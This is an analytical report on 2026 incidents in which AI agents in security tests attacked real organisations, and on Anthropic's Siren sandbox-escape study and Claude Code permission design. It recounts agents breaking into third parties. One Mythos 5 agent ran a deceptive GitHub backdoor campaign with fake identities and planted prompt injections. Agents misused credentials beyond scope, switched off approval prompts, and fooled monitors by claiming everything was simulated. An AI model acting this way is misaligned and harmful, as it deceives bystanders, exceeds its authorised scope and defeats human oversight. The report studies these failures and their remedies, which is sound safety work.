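They first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize the real internet at all. They showed fresh copies of the model each result the original had received from its tools, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of these results to come from real systems, while the original had clearly labeled only about 1% that way during the incident. The gap was smaller for the research model, which read 31% of the evidence as real while it was debating the question, compared with 66% for a fresh copy shown the same evidence.

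The next experiment counts most strongly against the July account. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its package plan, researchers inserted evidence that it was dealing with a real system. The share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it kept acting outside the test stayed at about 45%. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause of the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

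Mythos 5 stopped trying to upload the package by its original route only when it was told explicitly that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of continuations. A reminder of which systems were in scope also worked, but its effect faded quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time after it had taken three more turns. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw it in all three incidents.

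A mistaken belief that it had permission explains more of Opus 4.7's behavior. When researchers interrupted it during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission. Evidence that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden cut the share of continuations in which the model touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and in most of those it only read things. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the share to zero. But the model raised the question of permission itself in only 1.5% of continuations, and when researchers asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that nobody had.

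The research model's decision to stop, the best news in July, turned out to be partly luck. When researchers replayed the transcript from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. It was much more willing to give up earlier in the task. When its instructions offered a working way to quit without penalty, it abandoned the task every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times. A working quit command might therefore have prevented two of the four incidents, and it is a simpler safeguard than any that involves the model's judgement.

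Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and found hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it never wrote down. These tools can produce false statements, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own. The other experiments also have weaknesses, because models did most of the grading and a model that takes over an attack halfway through may continue simply because the attack is already under way.

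Anthropic rebuilt the exercise as a simulation to see how newer models would behave. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake, which was true in this case. Anthropic built the simulation to provoke bad behavior, so the percentages don't measure how often the models would act this way in ordinary use. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

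Anthropic found no single cause in Mythos 5's training. Many of its training environments are simulated, which may have biased its models toward assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practiced on exercises that included impossible tasks and rewarded the model for accepting failure on them. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. Its choice gave Claude no extra access, but it sacrificed some caution for usability in a model that would soon run with its filters off.

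### Meta and Google find the same fault

Models from other developers also reached real companies during Irregular's tests. Meta confirmed one case on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed" the model, Muse Spark, onto the internet, where it exploited a security flaw at another company. Irregular confirmed that this was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and said it involved no sandbox escape. The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that the model also altered the company's internal systems (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, The Straits Times). Meta promised a full account once it had the facts.

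Google's case took longer to come out. Its Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May, and Google confirmed this on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. Irregular told Sabin (2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*) that it had notified the developers concerned in late July, so Google had apparently known for about seven weeks. Google confirmed that Gemini had guessed login details and used public information to enter three websites it took for authorized targets, and that the model stopped after determining they belonged to real companies. The Journal is the source for the finer details, such as the repeated password guessing in one run and the logins found in public code repositories in the other two. It also seems to be the source for the claim that Gemini retrieved no information, which *Gemini hacked multiple companies in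 cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) gives only as reported.

Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) adds that Google reported no damage and didn't consider the behavior misalignment. The second judgement deserves some caution, because Anthropic made a similar one in July and changed its mind after six weeks of closer study. Gemini did stop when it recognized that the companies were real, which is better than Opus 4.7 did. But Claude's research model also stopped, and replays showed that this one decision proved little.

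Irregular's published explanation of the Opus 4.7 case covers the clash of names that led Claude to a real company, but not why Claude was online. The Record reports that Irregular blamed "human oversight" and said the real web domain wasn't widely known. Irregular also pointed out that someone can register a domain after a test's designers have chosen it for a fictional company. The Record adds that OpenAI has acknowledged a similar incident with one of its models.

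### No barrier to defeat

None of these cases shows how strong a sandbox is. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction stating that the models did not "escape". Mythos 5 got online with login details it had found during the exercise, and the research model went through the machines it was supposed to attack, but finding logins and taking over machines was the assigned task. Beyond those steps, the connection was open where Anthropic thought there was a closed boundary.

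It is less clear whether anyone left the internet connection open on purpose. According to statements on the record, it was a misconfiguration, and no developer chose to give its agents internet access. Irregular told the Journal that Gemini wasn't supposed to be able to get online, and Anthropic writes that neither company knew the connection was open. But an unnamed source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers weren't fully aligned on procedures for tests that typically do have internet access, and another told Gold that some test environments have limited access, to resemble real attacks. Irregular's staff may therefore have seen nothing odd in a connection that Anthropic assumed was absent.

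But nobody noticed the mistake until late July, when Anthropic looked for it because of another company's accident. The route that Opus 4.6 found in January was still open when the research model used it. Anthropic says that checking every path to the internet before the tests, or watching the logs during them, would have helped expose the problem sooner. An operator's statement that a test is sealed is therefore weak evidence unless someone has recently tried to break out of it.

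The models were a poor second line of defense. Break-ins were rare, occurring in only six of the 141,006 runs in the first review, and all six were hacking exercises. But in each case the agent had been told that it was confined, and it treated other people's systems as part of the exercise.

That false belief can mislead a monitor too. When Anthropic replayed the incidents to a monitor that reads transcripts after the fact, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reviewing model in Claude Code would have stopped the attacks by Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 but blocked only 7% of the research model's actions, possibly because they looked like a normal exercise. The filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three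 attacks, but also the legitimate part of the test.

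## The UK AI Security Institute gives agents internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests new AI models for dangerous abilities. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, while Anthropic was searching its records for tests that had gone online by accident, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times and deliberately gave the agents internet access. In ten of those runs, an agent took action against people or organizations that had nothing to do with the exercise.

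### The design of the test

AISI ran the exercise to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Cyber ranges are simulated company networks where agents can practice attacks. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35, and five other models for the remaining 44. Each agent had to break into the simulated networks to retrieve a flag, working in a virtual machine that separated it from the rest of AISI's systems.

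AISI left internet access on so that the agents could download tools and work under conditions like those of a skilled human attacker. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope, but it contained no rules for using the internet. AISI writes that the need for such rules had not been clear with alignment-trained models.

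### What the agents did online

AISI counted 19 actions on the live internet that it had not authorized, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

That agent had failed to get into the range by the intended route. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), it searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise and found two real software developers by coincidence. One match was between a project's name and a keyword from the exercise. The agent decided to insert malicious code into software that one of the developers maintained, expecting a machine inside the range to install it. Neither developer had any connection to AISI, so even a successful attack would not have brought the agent closer to the flag.

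The agent kept at this for 34 hours. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and submitted the code on the code-sharing site GitHub. It used the false identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the record of its changes and vouched for itself from a second account. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent files and messages directly to real people, and planted prompt injections for AI coding tools.

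Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes some of the agent's reasoning from AISI's technical report. Early on, the agent rejected one method because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table". It then wavered on whether its surroundings were simulated. Eventually it wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and continued. AISI still isn't certain when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world.

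Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, much as OpenAI's agents had used their message board. GPT-5.6 Sol also picked up a login that another developer's agent had left in public. Its second action was to put a server containing attack material on the open internet. OpenAI says the setup didn't work and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

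AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It largely credits people for this, including a member of the public who was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI writes that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, because avoiding it depended on human vigilance and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

### How staff noticed, and what they changed

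On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

AISI responded quickly once the alarm was raised, but the unsanctioned behavior had started on 25 July. The alarm came from general monitoring because AISI had no live monitoring of the test itself. An agent that did the same things without Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer. Obsolete asks why AISI was running such a test without better live monitoring and internet controls four days after OpenAI had announced its own incident. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement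 quickly enough as models improved.

In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could solve the exercise only by going beyond its scope. OpenAI's agents had been under similar pressure from tasks they couldn't solve. But the prompt mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other tests, and it is now building them into the cyber ranges. Staff must justify internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen, as well as checks to confirm that the intended route to a solution works. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that AISI has scanned around 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests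 for similar behavior.

In December, AISI published results from a harder hacking test, which suggest that its new caution has lasted. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that it ran the whole test "with the internet off". But a misconfigured router let the agents reach protected parts of the simulated network from the start, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. The error put nobody outside the test at risk, but it is another case where a test's designers were wrong about what their agents could reach.

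### Why the rate can't be set beside Anthropic's

Ten of AISI's 122 runs is about 8%. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 0.002%. Press coverage such as Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) described the two cases side by side, so a reader could easily conclude that agents misbehaved almost 4,000 times as often at AISI as in Anthropic's runs.

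The two rates aren't comparable, mainly because their denominators count different kinds of runs. All of AISI's runs had internet access, but most of Anthropic's may never have had a way to reach the internet. An agent in a sealed environment can't attack a real company, so including sealed runs lowers the rate regardless of how reckless the agent is.

The two organizations also counted different things. Anthropic's three incidents were successful break-ins at real organizations. AISI counted any unsanctioned action, including failed attempts, and its total might well be zero by Anthropic's standard. The tasks and the mix of models differed too. AISI had sometimes made a hard exercise look impossible, and Mythos 5 made up more than a third of its runs.

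Comparing models within AISI's test is only slightly more reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one run, so the other nine runs with such actions must be Mythos 5's. That is 21% of Mythos 5's runs, against 3% of Sol's. But The Hacker News warns that Mythos 5's 17 actions against Sol's two is "a count, not a rate", because AISI hasn't established that it tested the two models under matching conditions. Some agents also reused what others had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. The 8% can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave outside this test.

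### Keeping to an assignment when nothing prevents leaving it

AISI gave the agents internet access in this test, so they could reach GitHub without getting past any barrier. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's own systems, but no agent tried to break out of them, so the test doesn't show how strong they were. The test measures whether an agent keeps to its assignment when it could easily do otherwise.

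It measures this imperfectly because AISI left part of the assignment unstated. An agent that registers an account with an outside service to help with its task could reasonably think it has permission. Deceiving a stranger into accepting malicious code is much harder to excuse, particularly for an agent that had already ruled out real-world harm.

AISI (2026) published a follow-up on 23 October examining why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the rate of attacks didn't fall when the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model would agree that an attack would be harmful and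 then carry it out. It also wrongly called real targets simulated but never called simulated targets real. If the model had simply been confused, it should sometimes have made the opposite error, so this supports Anthropic's later view that biased reasoning was part of the problem.

Anthropic also replayed the incident, and from one point in the transcript Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026). These replays compare the models better than the raw counts from July because each model faced a similar situation. They also show that open internet access and missing filters did not make the July behavior inevitable.

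### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated internet

AISI next built a test in which an agent could attempt the same kind of attack without reaching anyone. It lists the published results under 28 September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI used a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, switched off the filters against hacking, and simulated everything the agent could contact. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the agent first received a summary of earlier failed attempts, so it started in roughly the same position as the Mythos 5 agent in July.

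In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, meaning that it got malicious code into software that other people install. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

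Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. This is an improvement only if somebody is there to refuse, and here an automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The 29.2% figure reflects both willingness and skill, because failed attempts don't count as completed attacks. It presumably also depends on how easily the simulated maintainers were fooled, whereas the real maintainer in July was not fooled. According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have acted differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

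OpenAI claims nearly the opposite in the safety testing document that accompanied Astra, saying that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Both findings could be correct, because a model can be more careful in routine work and still go further when a hard task pushes it toward an attack. OpenAI's evidence includes a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, while AISI put the model in a hacking exercise that had already gone badly.

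### Do hacking tests say anything about ordinary use?

One objection is that the hacking is unsurprising, because AISI told these agents to hack, removed the filters that would have stopped them and gave them internet access. Willison described the July incident as AISI having "accidentally attacked other companies" with the safety filters off. AISI accepts that its test design partly enabled the behavior, but says it has no clear indication of anything similar outside testing. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behavior immediately.

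Nothing blocked the attack because the filters were missing, but that doesn't explain why the agent chose to deceive people. Anthropic writes that the underlying failures are "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents", although it links them to the model's behavior in evaluations rather than in ordinary use. In July, AISI also reported, again based on tests, that every model it had examined for cheating had attempted it.

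OpenAI's coding simulation is closer to everyday work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for more serious misbehavior by Astra in the simulation across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra extracted a login and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. In another, it altered a script to get around a safeguard on a live system. Astra also enabled every available action, turned off the approval prompts, and then scheduled an automated job.

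These agents exceeded their assignments in ordinary software work, but rarely. Astra was flagged about once in 1,600 tasks, far below the 29.2% rate in AISI's simulation, and none of these cases involved a campaign against a stranger. The objection is therefore right about how often to expect such behavior, and probably about how severe it would be. But companies give agents many tasks, and a company that ran 10,000 a day at Astra's rate would get about six flags daily.

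## Anthropic's Siren test of agents in sandboxes with a known hole

The agents that attacked outsiders in 2026 were nearly all doing hacking exercises, so those cases don't show how an agent doing ordinary work would treat a hole in its sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), which Anthropic published on 24 November, describes a test of this. Anthropic deliberately weakened sandboxes and gave Claude routine tasks in them, with something outside the sandbox that would help Claude finish.

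### Able to leave and inclined to leave

An agent escapes a sandbox only if it can find and use a way out and is inclined to take it. Researchers usually test the ability by telling an agent to break out. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, which researchers at Oxford and AISI built for this purpose. AISI reports that models told to escape often could when the sandbox had common setup mistakes. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), the security writer Schneier quotes a tester who concluded from the repeated successes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent skilled at hacking.

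Neither result shows what an agent would do if nobody had asked it to escape. A newer model may also be more able to escape but less inclined to, or the reverse. O'Rahilly and Kaviani point out that more capable models are better at finding exits and can do more once outside. A more capable model therefore has to be less inclined to escape than its predecessor for the risk to stay the same.

### How Siren works

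Anthropic built 26 sandboxes with five common isolation tools, ranging from light separation between programs to full virtual machines. Each contains a configuration mistake or a publicly known flaw that is easy to find. According to Clubic, a French technology site, Anthropic chose easy holes so that the test would measure whether Claude chose to use them and depend as little as possible on its skill. An agent that gets out lands in an outer sandbox that is cut off from the real world.

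Anthropic calls all of this sandbox escape, although some of the holes are misconfigurations. Because Anthropic made every hole itself, the results don't measure how strong any sandbox is.

The tasks are everyday system maintenance, and some are impossible to finish inside the sandbox. The bait is an important file, a login credential or an imitation of an internet service. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) explains that each scenario also includes text that tempts the agent, for example by asking it to search thoroughly, stressing the stakes or adding urgency. Anthropic had Claude write and test this text, and AI judges rejected anything that was unrealistic or gave the agent permission to leave the sandbox.

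Anthropic ran six models through more than 1,700 scenarios. The two older models were Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the fake package and the GitHub campaign. The four recent ones were Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic tested them without the safeguards in its products so that the results would reflect the models' own behavior.

### Looking outside and misusing what is there

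Anthropic recorded whether a model reached outside the sandbox, which meant looking at or trying to access anything beyond it, and whether the model then used the bait. It counted the use as misaligned (called misuse here) if no reasonable reading of the scenario allowed what the model did with the bait.

Suppose an agent has to repair a backup job and can't find the password. If it lists the files on the machine that hosts its sandbox, it has reached outside the sandbox. If it takes a password from one of those files and runs the backup, it has used the bait. Whether this is misuse depends on the instructions. An agent told to use the backup account's password, wherever the team keeps it, could reasonably think this was allowed. It couldn't reasonably think so if the password belonged to somebody else's account and nothing in the task mentioned it.

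The recent models reached outside the sandbox in 21–32% of scenarios and misused what they found in 0.6–1.6%. The misuse rate was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. In a typical case, the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and uses it to run a command, having concluded that the task permits this. The researchers take this as a sign that the model prioritizes its task over security.

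Some news reports confuse these measures. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren* says the 5.5 models left the sandbox in 0.6–1.6% of scenarios, and concludes that the problem has practically disappeared. That figure is too low by a factor of at least 13, because even the recent model that reached outside least often did so in 21% of scenarios. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reprints Anthropic's announcement with the correct range, but presents the misuse figures as how often models "went rogue" or fell for the trap, although a model that goes outside to look at the bait has arguably fallen for at least part of the trap.

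Reaching outside the sandbox matters even if the agent does nothing worse, because reading a file it shouldn't see may already have exposed something private. But it is much weaker evidence of bad intent than a worse action would be. Anthropic also ran versions of the scenarios with parts of the tempting text removed, and wording about permissions or searching widely may have prompted some of the reaching, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説*. An agent told to look everywhere might not realize that it should stay inside the sandbox.

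### What made agents stay inside

Anthropic's easiest remedy was to add a description of the sandbox and six rules to the model's standing instructions. The rules forbid, among other things, reading the host machine's files outside the workspace, using credentials unrelated to the task and sending data to destinations that aren't permitted. They also require the agent to stop and notify someone if the task needs access it hasn't been granted. With these instructions, models reached outside the sandbox 68–96% less often, and the recent models' rates fell to about 2% or less.

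Even with the rules, Mythos 5 reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios. Since the rules cut each model's rate by at least 68%, it must have reached outside in roughly three quarters of scenarios or more without them. The recent models reached outside less than half as often, and when they did, at most about 8% of scenarios ended in misuse, compared with at least a quarter for Mythos 5.

The large effect of Siren's rules on recent models suggests that the models often overstepped limits because they didn't know them or didn't have them in mind. This also fits earlier cases such as the misconfigured hacking tests, in which Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access but not what to do if it found some. Siren's rules apply whether or not the barrier works, and whoever writes them doesn't need to know where the hole is. But their effect may wear off during long jobs. When Anthropic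 replayed the July incidents, the effect of scope reminders wore off within a few turns.

As a second remedy, Anthropic gave the agent a tool for reporting the hole to the people who run the sandbox, which lowered the rate of reaching outside by 7–33 percentage points. The largest drop must belong to one of the older models, since no recent model started above 32%. With a further tool that let the agent see whether another model had already reported the hole, the recent models reached outside in 1.1–10% of scenarios. O'Rahilly and Kaviani write that the agent worth building is one that finds such a hole, stays inside and tells somebody. A reporting tool might have helped with the few OpenAI agents that thought they had nobody to tell about the attack on Hugging Face, though not with those that thought reporting wasn't their task.

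The third remedy was auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a model checks each action before it runs. Anthropic replayed the episodes of misuse to the checking model, which blocked the first command aimed at the bait in 96–100% of cases. That is far better than auto mode's general record on "overeager" actions, but the comparison is skewed in auto mode's favor because the researchers had adjusted the checking model using these same episodes. They also tested it only on shell commands, and some of Claude Code's tools, including those that read files, bypass the check.

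With all three remedies together, misuse fell to zero for five of the models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. The number of attempts was limited, so the true rate for those five could be above zero. If Anthropic repeated all 1,700 scenarios, a model that misbehaves nearly 0.2% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no misuse.

The remedies also lowered two models' completion rates by about nine percentage points on tasks that they could have done without leaving the sandbox, presumably because the models stopped when they didn't have to. That is a noticeable loss for a product that people buy to get work done. Anthropic had already faced a similar trade-off when it chose between two versions of Mythos 5.

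Anthropic says operators still have to configure and patch their sandboxes, because the remedies only make an agent less likely to leave. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) points to the company's documentation for the agents it hosts, which states that a model's behavior is not a security control. The documentation warns that an agent may act on outside websites in ways the user didn't request, and may try another route when blocked.

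### Did the recent models behave because they suspected a test?

In 43–67% of scenarios, the recent models wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, with Sonnet 5.5 the most suspicious. The two older models did so in 29% and 36%. The models that behaved best were also the most suspicious, which seriously weakens the evidence that they would behave as well outside a test. O'Rahilly and Kaviani acknowledge that they can't tell whether suspicion makes the models more careful or whether training produced both traits.

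AISI has described the same difficulty in one of its own experiments, where an agent worked out from the nature of its deployment and what it knew about AISI that it was in a sandboxed test. Such an agent may no longer behave as it would in normal use, and AISI doubts that removing identifying details from the environment would be enough to prevent this.

The suspicion that models put into words explains only part of the improvement, unless the bait happened to be unusually easy to resist in the scenarios where they voiced none. In the worst combination of the published figures, a model voices suspicion in 67% of scenarios and misuses the bait in 1.6%. Even if all the misuse happened in scenarios without voiced suspicion, the rate there would be just under 5%, compared with Mythos 5.1's 12.7% across all its scenarios.

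The main weakness of this calculation is that it misses suspicion models don't write down. Mythos 5 may have had such suspicion during its July incident. If the recent models also silently suspect a test in most of the remaining scenarios, the calculation gives only a loose limit.

Suspecting a test may not make an agent more careful. In the misconfigured hacking tests, Claude models justified carrying on by reasoning that everything was simulated. An agent might hold back if it thinks its restraint is being graded, but it might also use the password if it thinks the password is fake and using it does no harm. The suspicious models in Siren could have reasoned either way, so their suspicion might have raised some of the misuse figures.

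More realistic scenarios would help, but they are difficult to make. AISI built a tool for testing whether models sabotage research. When AISI ran real work tasks through the tool, models couldn't reliably tell the tool's versions from the originals, but the scenarios it generated to test safety were still somewhat recognizable as tests. Siren's scenarios are probably easy to recognize, because real work is unlikely to combine an easy hole, a useful credential just beyond it and a request to search everywhere.

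### From tempting scenarios to ordinary work

Anthropic says Siren's rates don't estimate how often agents behave this way in real use. Most real tasks don't combine an easy hole, bait and text designed to encourage the agent, and Anthropic's products have safeguards that it switched off for this test. Both differences should make the real rate lower, probably by a lot.

But companies run agents in large numbers. If 100 agents each faced a situation like Siren's and acted independently, a misuse rate of 0.6–1.6% would give a 45–80% chance that at least one of them misused what it found. Communication between agents makes this worse, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face. Siren's published results don't show how a model responds when other agents are already outside the sandbox and urging it to join them.

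Mythos 5's result also complicates Anthropic's view that Claude is unlikely to behave as it did in the hacking incidents unless someone asks for a cyberattack. Nobody asked for one in Siren, yet Mythos 5 misused outside resources in a quarter of scenarios. The scenarios were built to provoke such misuse, and using a stray credential to finish a maintenance job is far less serious than breaking into a company. But what Anthropic called recklessness, putting the task ahead of the limits, evidently wasn't confined to hacking exercises.

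The recent models may have learned to pass this kind of test without becoming more careful in general. Anthropic had added training that discourages crossing boundaries, both in the examples its models learn from and in a few of the environments where they practice by trial and error. The more those environments resemble Siren, the less a good score on Siren predicts how the models will behave in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic credits this training with part of the improvement but says it doesn't fully explain the result for Mythos 5.2. That model's use of outside resources fell during trial-and-error training, and the researchers struggle to explain why. An improvement that its developer can't explain is harder to rely on, because the next round of training could undo it just as unexpectedly.

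Anthropic also designed the test, ran it and chose what to publish. Claude wrote the temptations, and AI judges filtered them. The company has an interest in good results for the models it currently sells, though it did publish a 25.8% misuse rate for a model it had released only months earlier. The outside investigation that Anthropic and METR agreed on covers the incidents in the misconfigured hacking tests, not Siren.

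Anthropic now runs Siren on every new Claude model before release to find behavior it may need to correct. This is useful, but the company will keep adjusting its models in response to the results. A low score will therefore gradually become weaker evidence that a model would stay inside a sandbox with an unintended hole, unless Anthropic keeps writing new scenarios or lets outsiders write some that its training teams never see.

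## How Anthropic widened what Claude may do in its products

Anthropic switched off its product safeguards to run Siren. Since 2025 it has redesigned those safeguards several times, largely so that Claude can work with fewer interruptions. In May 2026, Anthropic explained why it now routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and said the change had made its developers more productive.

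Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing as Claude gains abilities and access. It accepts the larger possible damage because agents can now do work that used to take a person or a whole team, so holding them back means giving up more than it did before. Its engineers then have to limit how much damage a failure can do.

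This is direct evidence that Anthropic widened access on purpose, knowing that a failure could do more harm. But the access Anthropic calls routine is to its own services. It doesn't say how many of its developers give Claude that much access, or claim that customers do the same. It also doesn't distinguish what users lose when an agent goes unused from what Anthropic loses, though it earns money when people use Claude.

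The policy also has limits. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the potential damage too great. It expects to release similarly capable models more broadly once defenders have strengthened critical systems.

### Three products with different boundaries

Claude has the least access in the chat service claude.ai. It can write and run code, but only in a container on Anthropic's servers, where files last for one session. The container can't reach the user's own files, and the user isn't asked to approve commands, so Anthropic alone sets the container's limits. If code broke out, it would threaten Anthropic's systems and other customers rather than the user's computer. Anthropic calls the potential damage minimal, but the lack of a lasting workspace also limits what Claude can do. Separately from the container, Claude can use connectors to reach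 outside services.

Claude Code runs on the user's computer, and the user grants the exceptions. Anthropic thought this workable because the typical user is a developer who can read a command and judge what it will do. An optional sandbox, enforced by the operating system, lets commands change files only in the project folder and blocks the network by default. A process outside the sandbox decides whether the sandbox applies to each command. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explained in May 2026 that when a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox if the user agrees. A user or company can turn this option off. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it.

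Anthropic describes Claude Code's blast radius as the "local workspace". That is accurate for what sandboxed commands can change, but they can read most of the computer. Without the sandbox, a careless approval can let a command do anything the developer's account can do.

Claude Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to judge commands, so it wanted a boundary that is always on and doesn't depend on the user's expertise. The first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine with access only to a folder the user had chosen and a folder of Claude's settings. Passwords stayed outside the virtual machine, and nothing in this version could authorize a command to run outside it. Users can make a folder read-only, or let Claude change files but not delete them, and a company's administrators can restrict which folders employees may share. A misbehaving agent could still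 ruin the chosen folder, and it could reach further through any connectors the user added.

The virtual machine also kept out companies' security software. Company administrators can collect records of what Claude did, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code's original design relied on developers reading what they approved. Within weeks of the launch, Anthropic saw that developers paid less attention as they answered more prompts, which it calls approval fatigue. Anthropic put the share of prompts that users approve at 93% in May and 97% in August.

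As with OpenAI's reviewing model, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives better evidence from a controlled study. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, and harmless requests can't explain it because every planted command was dangerous. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, so they had less to lose than most developers and may have been less careful from the start.

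Approval can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several flaws in Claude Code, three of which let a downloaded project run commands before the user agreed to trust it. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code ignore a project's settings until the user accepts the trust prompt.

Anthropic first addressed approval fatigue with a sandbox, released in October 2025. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. Without network limits, a hijacked agent can send out whatever it can still read. If only the network is restricted, it can regain a connection by tampering with files elsewhere on the machine. With both limits in place, Anthropic let commands inside the sandbox run without asking for approval. This cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, but customers with different projects may see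 a larger or smaller drop.

The sandbox gave Claude more freedom within a smaller area. It took work to maintain, because users had to configure each new capability, and any task that needed the network or the rest of the machine required an exception. Many users preferred to skip the permission prompts. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with those checks turned off.

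### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 for people who would otherwise turn the checks off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the existing default safe but said that with it "you can't kick off a large task and walk away".

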